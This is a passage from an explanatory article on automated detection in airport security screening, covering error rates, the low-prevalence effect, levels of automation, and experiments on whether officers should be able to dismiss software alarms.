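# Advice and automated action in airport security screening: what machines may decide and how people should supervise them

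## How airport screening works and how its errors are measured

Airport security screening is the inspection of passengers and their belongings before a flight to keep weapons, explosives and other banned objects off the aircraft. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency, is responsible for screening in the United States, while a common regulation sets the standards that airports must meet in the European Union. For decades, officers (called "screeners" in many studies) interpreted what scanners and cameras showed. Software now does a growing part of that interpretation. Sometimes it only alerts an officer, and sometimes its output alone is enough to send a suitcase to the hold or keep a gate shut. Whether it is wise to rely on software in these ways depends a good deal on how often software and officers each make mistakes, and what kinds they tend to make.

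### From the kerb to the gate

Observation begins in the terminal, where cameras record the crowd. Software compares faces with a watchlist or detects unauthorized movement, such as a person crossing the perimeter or following someone else through a secured door. Acoustic sensors detect and locate gunshots. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for airport operators, describes all these kinds of systems. They send alerts to the airport's security staff or to the police.

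At the identity check, a device photographs the passenger, compares the picture with the photograph on the identity document and shows the officer the result. The TSA's current device is CAT-2. Biometric Update's *DHS secretary turns long planned TSA upgrades into billion dollar talking point* says these automated units arrived in 2018. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that face capture and matching each succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in government tests.

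The passenger then puts bag, coat and laptop into trays. The scanner measures how strongly the contents absorb X-rays and produces an image for an officer at a screen. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that the colours are artificial. Orange stands for materials made of light elements, including most explosives but also food and cloth. Blue stands for metals, green for materials in between, and black for whatever the rays could not penetrate. Objects overlap and show through one another, so the officer also has to work out where one ends and the next begins, often in around six seconds.

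Newer scanners use computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. Detection software can mark suspicious regions in the image. An explosives detection system marks material that could be explosive, and an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) marks guns, knives and other banned objects. The officer either clears the bag, which then needs no further checks, or rejects it. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, an officer who has found nothing may still reject a bag because the image is too cluttered to rule out a threat.

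Meanwhile the passenger walks through a metal detector or stands in a body scanner. The scanner emits millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and reflect from the body and anything on it, metal or not. Software marks the position of any unexpected object on a generic outline of a person, and an officer beside the machine checks that spot. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a working paper the United States presented at a meeting of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, describes improved body scanners that the TSA is developing as an alternative to metal detectors. It also describes an automatic gate that guides passengers through the queue and starts the scan once they stand in the right place.

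All of this is primary screening, which every person and bag goes through. Some then get a closer check, called secondary screening. For cabin bags, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, this typically combines a hand search with explosive trace detection. In trace detection, an officer wipes the bag with a swab, and a machine analyses the swab for explosive residue and signals to the same officer whether there is an alarm. For people, the closer check is usually a pat-down.

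The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a separate route for checked bags. A CT scanner images each bag and software analyses the image. If the software finds no threat, the bag goes to the aircraft without an officer having looked at it. If the software raises an alarm, an officer views the image on a screen and either dismisses the alarm or sends the bag to an inspection room. This step is called on-screen alarm resolution. Some bags skip it and go straight to the inspection room because the X-rays could not penetrate part of the contents or because the conveyor system has lost track of which bag is which.

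Explosives detection systems can save a lot of labour. At the small airport in Scottsbluff, Nebraska, officers had to open every checked bag until the TSA installed one. HSToday reported that TSA officials then expected officers to open only about 5 percent of checked bags.

### From a score to an alarm

Holden and colleagues describe how an APIDS processes a scanner's image. The program cleans up the image, finds shapes that resemble banned objects, separates them from the clutter around them and compares them with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. This produces a confidence score, and a threshold determines which items go to a person for review. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report on checked-bag systems describes the output as a binary decision between alarm and non-alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, bags that score 0.51 and 0.99 raise the same alarm, and a bag that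 scores 0.49 raises none.

No threshold can separate every bomb from every harmless bag, because their scores overlap. Some foods and plastics resemble explosives in density and composition, and some threats produce faint or ambiguous images. Lowering the threshold catches more threats, but it also flags a far larger number of additional harmless bags.

The hit rate, H, is the share of bags containing a real threat that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless bags that trigger one. Engineers call these the probability of detection and the probability of false alarm. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* lists both, and the speed at which bags pass through, as the critical measures of a machine. A false alarm still counts as a software error if an officer dismisses it at the screen. The National Academies report that when the TSA asked for advice on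 reducing false alarms, its main concern included cases where the machine wrongly sent a bag to an officer in the first place.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates two things that H and F mix together. Sensitivity is how far apart the scores of threats and of harmless bags lie. The criterion is where the threshold sits. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is

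d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the curve, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes H and F together and leaves d′ as it was. Here is hypothetical software with a d′ of about 2.9 at three settings:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per million harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.73 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 50,000 |
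| Low | 0.98 | 0.20 | 200,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches eight more threats in every hundred but causes 150,000 more false alarms. To catch the extra threats without the extra false alarms, a manufacturer has to raise d′ with a better scanner or better software.

The same two rates apply to a machine and an officer working together, and they can be very different from the machine's rates alone. The National Academies give figures from a 1990s trial of a CT scanner at San Francisco International Airport. The figures are percentages of reference values, so only the proportions between them are informative. The machine alone scored 102 for detection and 150 for false alarms. With an operator resolving the alarms, the scores were 89 and 5. The operator removed 29 of every 30 false alarms and lost about one hit in eight, though the second figure is rough because it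 comes from a sample of 131. In the first of the tests, resolving an alarm took 50 seconds on average, and this step limited how many bags the system could handle.

### How often an alarm is true

An officer facing an alarm wants to know something that neither rate gives directly, namely how likely it is that this alarm is real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. It depends on H, on F and on p, the share of bags that contain a threat:

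PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The top of the fraction is the share of all bags that contain a threat and raise an alarm. The bottom is that share plus the share of all bags that are harmless but raise an alarm.

Suppose one bag in a million at a hypothetical airport contains a bomb, and the software runs at the middle setting above, with H = 0.9 and F = 0.05. For every million bags, it raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 55,500 is true. Raising the threshold to the high setting improves this only to about one in 13,700, and the software then misses more than a quarter of the bombs.

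The PPV is this low because bombs are so rare, not because the software is bad. An alarm makes a bomb 18 times more likely (H divided by F), but that only raises the chance from one in a million to about 18 in a million. No plausible improvement in the software would make the chance large while bombs remain so rare. The PPV is higher for more common objects, such as guns. US officers stopped 5,028 firearms at checkpoints in the first nine months of 2024, and wherever p is ten times higher, the PPV is very nearly ten times higher too. A single "accuracy" figure for a scanner that looks for both guns and bombs is therefore of little use to an officer judging a particular alarm.

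### Why officers miss rare threats

Rarity also affects the person at the screen. In psychology experiments, people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment that established this, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

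*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, hardly changes. The size of the shift is open to some doubt because smaller studies reported larger effects, but its direction is not in doubt. Professional experience did not reliably reduce the shift.

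Most of those experiments used targets in 2 to 5 percent of images, far more than any airport sees. The best evidence on rarer objects comes from a phone game called Airport Scanner. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches by its players and found that detection varied with the logarithm of an item's frequency and was very poor for the rarest items. Players have less at stake than officers, so the figures do not transfer directly, but nothing in the pattern suggests that detection stops falling at an acceptable level as items become rarer.

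Remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also raised false alarms. Making people respond more slowly did not help. Bursts also worked with real officers in a study described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers examined five sets of bags, with banned objects rare in all but the fourth. Detection improved in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth.

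Airports have a permanent version of this remedy, called threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the officer reports the threat, a message reveals that it was a projection. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system is meant to show officers threats more often than real ones occur, give them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measure their hit rate on the job. At many European airports, an officer whose hit rate falls below a minimum must complete more training and pass a test before screening again.

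Experiments support the idea, with a serious limit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters, and mixed in extra images that always contained a target. The students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. But when the extra images always contained the same one of the two letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that the extra images drew people's gaze towards shapes like the ones they had recently been finding. Letters are much simpler than luggage, and a varied set of weapon images might improve the search for weapons in general. Still, these results suggest that an officer who has practised on stored images of one kind of threat may be no better prepared for a threat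 that looks different.

Feedback can help or hurt. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right makes the shift larger, presumably because they are nearly always told that there was nothing there. In the last of Becker and colleagues' experiments, extra images helped even without feedback, and people who received feedback only on those images did better overall. Threat image projection resembles feedback on the extra images alone, since its messages concern threats that were on the screen.

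The hit rates that the system records, such as the 88 percent at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, probably overstate how many real bombs officers would find. When 51 officers from that airport rated 600 projected images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic, for instance because the object sat at an implausible angle or lay where no attacker would leave it. Such images are likely to be easier to spot than a real threat. The hit rates are still useful for comparing officers, since those who do well on projections also do well in certification tests.

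## Where advice ends and action begins, and the argument for advice only

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. If software draws a red frame around a bottle of shampoo and an officer sees at a glance what it is, the mistake wastes a few seconds. If the same alarm sends the bag straight to a hand search, the passenger loses several minutes, and an alarm that brings armed police can do far more harm. A threat the software misses also matters less when an officer looks at every image anyway. Hit rates and false alarm rates are therefore a poor guide to the harm a system does unless one also knows whether it advises an officer or acts without one.

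### Scales of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four jobs: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each job a little or a lot, so they argued that a single grade of automation, which engineers usually use, leaves out too much. In a baggage scanner, the X-ray unit gathers the information and the detection software analyses it. The choice is whether to clear the bag or search it, and the conveyor carries out that choice. An airport can buy a scanner with highly automated analysis and still leave the choice entirely to an officer.

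For the choice itself, the paper adapted a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person hears about it afterwards. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and few real systems fit one of them neatly. The step from level 5 to level 6 is still useful to remember, because at level 6 the action no longer needs an officer's approval and goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

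The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) built on the same four stages in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance classifies a system by what it does and by how much authority its user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, gives four broad levels, numbered 0 to 3. The 2024 guidance splits each of levels 1 to 3 in two. EASA wrote the scheme for safety, and its airport examples concern runway debris, birds and drones. The screening examples in this table therefore only illustrate how the levels would apply.

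| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | Screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user | Software logs the image quality of each scanner |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | A red frame appears on an X-ray image |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | The frame comes with a suggestion to search the bag |
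| 2A | Decides and acts, while a person can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Software diverts a bag while an officer watches with a stop button |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, while a person follows and can step in | Partial | Software routes the bags of several lanes and an officer corrects it |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override it after an alert | Limited | A row of automatic gates calls an attendant when a passenger is stuck |
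| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A suitcase without an alarm travels to the aircraft unseen |

"The officer has the final say" describes a procedure poorly, because it can be true even when the system both decides and acts. At level 2A, the authority column still gives the person full authority over such a system. EASA's example is an automatic landing. The pilot can abort it, but if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft lands.

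The guidance also assigns a system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and applicants who are in doubt should assume the higher level. By that rule, a scanner that refers alarmed bags to an officer and clears all the others by itself belongs at level 3B. Its manufacturer could object that an officer is still involved in the task as a whole, and that the guidance warns against dividing a system into small functions because this can push its level too high. EASA has not settled the question for checkpoints. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed new issue of the guidance, open for comment until August, which extends to level 3 systems whose human user may be far away or absent.

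*AI Considerations* (Ray, 2026), a set of slides from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, uses plainer words, distinguishing a tool, an assistant, a collaborator and a "role redefiner". With a tool, the person carries the full mental load. They verify an assistant's output, adjudicate with a collaborator, and oversee a role redefiner, which decides or acts by itself. "Role redefiner" fits alarm-only viewing well, because an officer who used to search every image for anything suspicious now judges only what the software has marked.

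### A test for advice and action

A level of automation describes a whole system, but the same system can advise on one bag and decide what happens to the next. For a particular case, it is more useful to ask what happens to the bag or the person if the officer does nothing or never sees the case. If the result is the same whatever the software's output, the software has only advised. Otherwise it has acted or, more exactly, the people who installed it have acted through it.

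At a checkpoint where officers view every bag, a red frame on an X-ray image is advice, because if the officer does nothing, the bag waits at the screen whether or not its image has a frame.

Under alarm-only viewing, a bag without an alarm goes back to its owner, cleared by the software's output alone. For an alarmed bag, the software causes a short wait for an officer and gives advice about what should follow. The algorithm may be the same as in the red-frame case. SeeTrue, which develops detection software for cabin baggage, describes alerts that an operator reviews in the scanner's ordinary interface. It also says that its algorithm, combined with a certified explosives detection system, allows "image on alarm only" operation, the industry's usual name for alarm-only viewing. The airport's procedure, not the software, determines which of the two arrangements passengers get.

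An automatic gate that stays shut counts as action by the test, even though the gate has not moved, because a different output would have let the passenger through. How serious the action is depends on how soon someone comes. The hold may last a few seconds if an attendant is two metres away, but if nobody is on duty it lasts until the passenger finds help.

When a camera system reports a gun directly to the police, its output alone sends officers to the scene expecting a gun, though they still decide what to do when they arrive. If an operator in a control room first has to look at the picture and pass it on, the system has only advised the operator.

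By this test, even older screening equipment makes automated decisions. When a metal detector stays silent, the passenger walks on and nobody reviews the result. The same has long been true of checked bags that cause no alarm.

The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure all this. Holden and colleagues define it as a person reviewing the system's outputs before anyone acts on them, and give the example of an officer who confirms a flagged item on the screen before starting a bag search. The example covers bags that raise an alarm but leaves open whether anyone looks at bags that don't, although "no alarm" is also an output.

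Oversight that depends on alerts has a related weakness. At level 3A, a person steps in when the system signals that something needs attention. This can work for a stuck gate or a broken sensor, but not for a bomb that the software fails to recognise, because the software then sends no signal. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's proposed guidance, describes one possible answer, a separate oversight system that monitors the software in place of a person. Such a system would help with missed threats only to the extent that its mistakes differed from the software's.

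The test finds the cases that nobody reviews, but it doesn't measure the quality of a review, so an officer who approves every output without thinking still passes. EASA draws a stricter line for software tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

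### Four kinds of action

Screening systems that act can do four rather different things. They can refer a bag or person for a further check, clear them, hold or block them, or summon force or refuse travel. An error in each looks like this:

| Action | What goes wrong | Who bears the error | Can staff undo it? | Does anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring for a further check | An officer searches a harmless bag or person | The passenger, the staff and the queue | Largely, within minutes | Yes, when the search finds nothing |
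| Clearing | A threat goes on | Everyone aboard the aircraft | Only if someone finds out in time | Usually not |
| Holding or blocking | The right person cannot pass | The passenger | Yes, if staff are near and the flight has not left | The passenger does, and staff may |
| Summoning force or refusing travel | Police confront, or an airline turns away, the wrong person | That person, and sometimes bystanders | Often not | The person does, but may not learn the cause |

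A wrong referral is the mildest of these errors and by far the most common. Each search is a small imposition, though a pat-down is more than that for many people, and a passenger the software selects on every trip has a reasonable complaint. Referral is relatively safe to automate because it adds a human check. An officer who opens the bag and finds only shampoo corrects the error, and the search leaves a record of it.

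When software clears a bag, no person checks it. A wrong clearance does no harm to the passenger who owns the bag, but it puts strangers who had no part in the decision at risk. Routine work also leaves no trace of the mistake, so a forgotten pocketknife may travel on a flight without anyone ever noticing. An airport can count its unnecessary searches every day, but it finds out how many threats its software misses only by testing the software or after an attack.

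A single threshold also determines which bags the software refers and which it clears. Where no officer views the unalarmed images, the software clears every bag it does not refer. An airport that raises the threshold to spare passengers needless searches is therefore also clearing more bags.

Holding a passenger at a gate for five minutes is a nuisance if they have time to spare, but just before boarding closes it means a missed flight and is in effect a refusal of travel. Classifying gates by their design alone is therefore misleading, because the harm from a false rejection depends on how many staff are nearby and how quickly they respond.

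Summoning force differs from the rest because the alarm changes how people behave before anyone has checked it. Police who expect a gun approach a person differently from an officer who wants to look inside a bag. If the alarm was false, an apology can't undo the fright or any injury. Refusing travel is less dramatic, and staff can often put the passenger on a later flight, but the passenger may still miss a funeral or a job interview. The passenger may also have no way of finding out which record or match caused the refusal, which makes the error hard to contest and likely to happen again.

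### The argument for advice only

Some people hold that systems of this kind should only advise, whichever of these actions is at stake. An officer should decide each case, and nothing should happen to a bag or a person on the strength of the software's output alone. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Screening systems err often enough to do harm when their outputs take effect directly.
2. An officer who reviews the outputs catches enough of the errors.
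3. The review costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. When an airport coerces someone, a person must answer for the decision.

The claims about errors, about catching them and about cost form a single argument, which fails for any kind of action where one of the claims fails. The claim that a person must answer for the action is independent of them. It could justify review even where reviewers catch few errors, but it applies only to coercive actions. Letting a suitcase through doesn't coerce the passenger, so the case for having officers review clearances rests entirely on how well review works and what it costs.

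A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes but can also change a correct output to a wrong one, and the operator in the San Francisco trial did both. The value of review also depends on whether the officer and the software make the same mistakes. If both would misread the same cluttered image, having the officer check it adds a delay and a signature without improving security.

The claim about cost can be put as an inequality. On average, reviewing a case is worth it if

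qeL > c + n.

Here e is the share of cases in which the software errs, q is the share of those errors that the officer corrects, and L is the loss from one error. The cost of looking is c, and n is the average cost per case of the new mistakes officers introduce.

Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb, a very high figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that the software detects 90 percent of bombs, and that officers would find half of the rest if they viewed every image that caused no alarm. They would then find one extra bomb for roughly every 20 million images. At six seconds an image, that is about 33,000 hours of work, or $1.3 million at a hypothetical $40 an hour. Almost anyone would pay that to save an aircraft. If only one bag in a billion contains a bomb, finding one extra bomb takes 33 million hours and costs $1.3 billion, and people could reasonably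 disagree about whether to spend that money on other protection instead. These estimates leave out the harmless bags that officers would wrongly send to a search. They also assume a fixed number of bombs, although attackers may stay away from a checkpoint because they expect it to stop them.

The idea behind the last premise predates these machines. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. That rule may be too strict for an office, but it is more persuasive at an airport, where the decision may be to search someone's body or stop them from travelling. Someone subject to such a decision can reasonably expect a person to explain it, listen to an objection and take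 the blame if it was wrong.

### Who holds the position, and who wants more automation

The TSA has described its use of face recognition in these terms. In late 2023 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to end that use within three months of passage. A TSA official replied that the agency does not use the technology to replace human decisions, Government Executive (2024) reported. Airport staff have made similar statements for practical reasons. One airport told Holden and colleagues that people still review corrective actions there, and that it would need human involvement until AI got better at identifying false positives. This reason for limiting AI to advice would no longer apply if the error rate fell far enough.

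Some manufacturers also endorse the position. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Ortyl, a chief engineer at the technology company Leidos, calls AI a decision-support tool and says that humans remain central to adjudication. Igor Kudryashov, chief executive of the software company Quantum Detection, told International Security Journal's *Exploring AI and human oversight in security screening* that screening "should not become fully autonomous" and that operators keep authority over adjudication, secondary inspection and escalation. Kudryashov also says that regulators and customers are much more comfortable with AI that assists trained staff than with AI meant to replace them, so the position also has commercial advantages.

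Others want officers to view fewer images. Canada's screening authority, CATSA, says in *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026) that it is testing software for CT scanners in a mode where officers view only the images that trigger an alarm, and is working with the transport ministry towards an airport trial. It argues that officers would concentrate on higher-risk images and that detection would become more consistent. Smiths Detection (2026), a scanner manufacturer, announced European certification for software that lets operators "bypass routine image review", after earlier national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) publicly lists the product, along with SeeTrue's, as an automated prohibited items detection system.

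*Aviation security automation*, by Milbredt and three colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, goes furthest, examining the opportunities and risks of a fully automated security system in which passengers might not notice the checks. They think this goal is getting closer, and warn that attackers could tamper with the databases the system would depend on, including those that hold biometric data.

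The case for more automation rests largely on the weaknesses of officers. People miss rare targets, and airport threats are very rare. If officers spend most of the day looking at harmless bags, they might do better with fewer images and a higher proportion of suspicious ones. An advocate of automation can therefore accept that software often errs and still oppose limiting it to advice, by arguing that an officer's review would not catch enough of the errors or would not be worth its cost.

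### When software chooses what officers see

Several of these statements are less opposed than they sound. In the working paper it presented to an ICAO meeting in 2026, the United States says that staff use AI tools to support their expertise, not to replace it. It also says that automated detection allows officers "to focus on alarmed bags" and that the TSA maintains human oversight "for complex or ambiguous situations". Kudryashov, who wants people to make the final decision, also gives the first pass over the images to automation. The first pass is advice if it only marks images that officers will view anyway, but if it removes images from the queue, the software has made the final decision about each of them. The published statements do not make clear which kind of first pass is meant.

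The main conceptual objection to the position is that "advice only" has no clear meaning when the software selects the cases on which it gives advice. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise the same difficulty for EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. They point out that a process with several stages can have adequate human input in general and still be automatic for some of the people who go through it. An airport with alarm-only viewing could truthfully say that a trained officer reviews every alarm, even though, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, about 19 bags in 20 would pass without anyone looking at them.

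A supporter can reply by applying the rule to every case, whether or not the machine raises an alarm. That makes the position clear, but it also rules out alarm-only viewing, the long-established handling of checked bags and even the metal detector, which few people want to abolish. A supporter could try to exempt metal detectors because they are simple and engineers know well what they miss. But then the objection would apply only to poorly understood machines, and good enough testing might answer it.

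The alternative is to narrow the rule in one of two ways. Someone concerned mainly with passengers' liberty may let software clear people but require an officer to approve anything that burdens them. Someone concerned mainly with the safety of the flight may let software order extra checks but require an officer to approve every clearance. The liberty rule permits alarm-only viewing and forbids automatic referral, and the safety rule does the reverse. Supporters of both rules can say they favour "human decisions" even though they disagree about how to handle almost every bag.

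Software influences the result even when officers view every image, because a frame around one part of an image draws the eye away from the rest. But the officer still makes the decision, and with the whole image on the screen can find a knife that the software did not mark. Experiments are needed to establish whether officers do so in practice.

### Who answers for a threshold

The other conceptual objection, made on the slide from 1979, is that a computer must not decide because it cannot be accountable. This follows only if no person can answer for the computer's decisions. At an airport, the accountable people are those at a manufacturer, a regulator or a screening authority who chose or approved the threshold. Their choice affects far more passengers than any officer's does, they have months to think about it, and they can see error rates that an officer at the scanner cannot. It seems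 reasonable to hold them responsible, and perhaps more reasonable than blaming an officer who had six seconds to decide.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, gives a reason for caution. Agency laundering occurs when someone obscures their own moral responsibility by having a technology take an action and letting that keep others from demanding an account. An airport could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If a passenger complained about being held, the staff might say that the system raised an alarm, the airport might refer the complaint to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer might reply that the authority approved the settings. Holding someone responsible for the alarm threshold therefore requires an identifiable person or body, a record of why they chose the setting, and a way for affected passengers to reach them. This is harder to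 achieve because authorities have good reason to keep secret exactly what their scanners detect.

Even someone who is fully accountable for setting the threshold can explain why the system stops one harmless bag in twenty, but cannot explain why staff kept holding a particular passenger after she had shown her passport and told them she had just had surgery on her face. Only someone who was there and had the power to let her go can answer for that decision.

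The objector can fairly reply that an officer at the scene may have neither the time nor the information to judge independently, and may simply do what the screen suggests. Holden and colleagues describe the result as a false sense of accountability, in which people are responsible in theory but disengaged in practice. If review works this way, it gives the passenger little more than someone to blame. The premise that a person must answer for coercion therefore requires an officer who can see the evidence, has time to consider it and may overrule the machine. It also allows the person who set the threshold to be held responsible, since that person can answer for the rate of errors while the officer answers for what happened in a single case.

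### Which premises are questions of fact

How often a system errs is a factual question, which tests can answer if they use realistic bags, faces or scenes. Whether it errs "often enough to do harm" also depends on what counts as harm, though most people would include a needless confrontation with armed police. Whether reviewing officers catch enough of the errors is almost purely a factual question. To answer it, researchers have to compare the software alone with the software and an officer together, and count the errors that officers add as well as those they remove.

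The claim about cost is partly empirical and partly a value judgment. Experimenters can time a review, and an airport can calculate the wages and delay a search involves. But no measurement can determine how many minutes of other people's queueing would justify sparing one person a pat-down, or how much to spend on a very small chance of preventing a disaster. The premise about coercion is a moral claim, and a better scanner would not make it true or false. Evidence is indirectly relevant to it, because it can show whether officers can do the kind of review the premise requires under real conditions.

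The answers to these questions vary across the airport because reviewers have different information. An officer at a baggage scanner sees a detailed image of the contents, while an officer at a body scanner sees a mark on a generic outline. A control-room operator may have a blurred clip and a few seconds to judge it, and a gate attendant can compare the passenger with the passport. Baggage screening is the easiest of these to study, because experimenters can pack the bags themselves and so know which alarms an officer was right to dismiss.

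## When the machine raises an alarm: may an officer dismiss it?

When a scanner's explosives detection system raises an alarm on a cabin bag, airports handle it in one of two ways, which differ in what the officer at the screen may do next.

In on-screen alarm resolution, the officer sees the X-ray image with a red frame around the suspicious region. The officer decides, often within 15 seconds, whether the framed object could be an explosive. The officer also searches the rest of the image for weapons and anything else the software missed. If nothing looks dangerous, the officer dismisses the alarm and the passenger collects the bag. Otherwise, the bag goes to a colleague for secondary screening.

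Under automatic referral, the alarm alone sends the bag to secondary screening. The officer at the screen cannot cancel the alarm but still examines the image, because the software misses some bombs and does not look for guns or knives. An airport can get nearly the same result by leaving officers able to dismiss alarms but firmly instructing them not to.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a research centre in Zurich, reports that airports in most countries use automatic referral. The countries that prefer on-screen resolution do so mainly to save labour. Scanners that X-ray a bag from several angles, the usual type before CT, raise false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of bags, but simulations suggest that a checkpoint can search only about 5 percent by hand without extra staff. So where officers may dismiss alarms, the reason is usually to avoid queues more than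 a belief that a person should decide.

### What officers do with true alarms

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments with officers at two international airports, who differed in experience and in how well they knew detection software. They compared screening without software, with on-screen alarm resolution and with automatic referral. Automatic referral led to the best detection by officers and software together. It also produced slightly more false alarms, though the researchers thought an airport could handle them. Experienced officers detected complete bombs well without help, and the software improved their detection only of a kind of explosive target that is harder to recognise. Officers with less than a year in the job found more of both kinds with the software.

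This result is partly arithmetic. Automatic referral keeps every true alarm, while officers who may dismiss alarms can only lose some of them. If officers search equally well in both cases for what the software misses, automatic referral detects more threats unless officers never dismiss a true alarm. Researchers still had to measure how many true alarms officers dismiss.

An experiment published in 2020 did that with 122 officers, who resolved alarms on the screen in a simulated checkpoint. Each worked with one of three imaginary machines, which CASRA describes:

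| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Share of all alarms that officers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active on only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Officers accepted alarms about as often as alarms were true. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the first machine, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on the harder explosive targets, and officers and the machine together found fewer of these targets than the machine did alone. Officers had much less trouble with complete bombs, whose wires and other parts they learn to recognise.

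People who have met many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They aren't necessarily being careless. An officer who can't tell from the image whether the framed object is explosive, and who knows that seven alarms in ten are false, will be right more often by dismissing the alarm than by accepting it. But dismissing a true alarm is a far worse mistake than accepting a false one, because it may lead to the loss of an aircraft rather than a delay of a few minutes.

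The newsletter recommends that airports tell officers to refer every alarmed bag whenever the PPV is below 0.5. For explosives, the PPV is below 0.5 at every airport. The experiment reached a PPV of 0.3 only because roughly one image in eleven contained an explosive target. With threat image projection and covert tests, officers at a real checkpoint see a simulated explosive in 1 or 2 percent of images. Even if all of those counted as real threats, the first machine's PPV would be about 0.06.

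Officers are also worst at judging alarms when the images are hardest. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 98 officers on well-hidden threats, some in fairly clear images and others in cluttered ones. The software detected 75 percent of the bombs and had a false alarm rate of 9 percent. Officers dismissed 42 percent of the true alarms in the clear images and 54 percent in the cluttered ones. They accepted only 13 and 8 percent of the false alarms, so they could tell true alarms from false ones to some extent. In the clear images, officers with the software found more bombs than a separate group without it. But in both kinds of image, officers and software together found fewer bombs than the software did alone.

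### Alarms in the wrong place

Software can also raise an alarm on a dangerous bag for the wrong reason. Suppose it marks a block of cheese as a possible explosive while a knife lies at the other end of the bag. An officer who recognises the cheese is right that the marked item is harmless, but clearing the bag would still be a mistake.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how often this happens. They had 112 officers from one airport examine 534 images of bags, and analysed the results of 99 officers. Of the bags, 64 held a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and none held more than one threat. For every officer, the software correctly framed 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, but the researchers placed the wrong alarms differently for each of three groups. The first group saw them all on harmless bags.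 The second saw them all on bags that held a gun or a knife, with the frame around something else. The third saw 16 of each kind.

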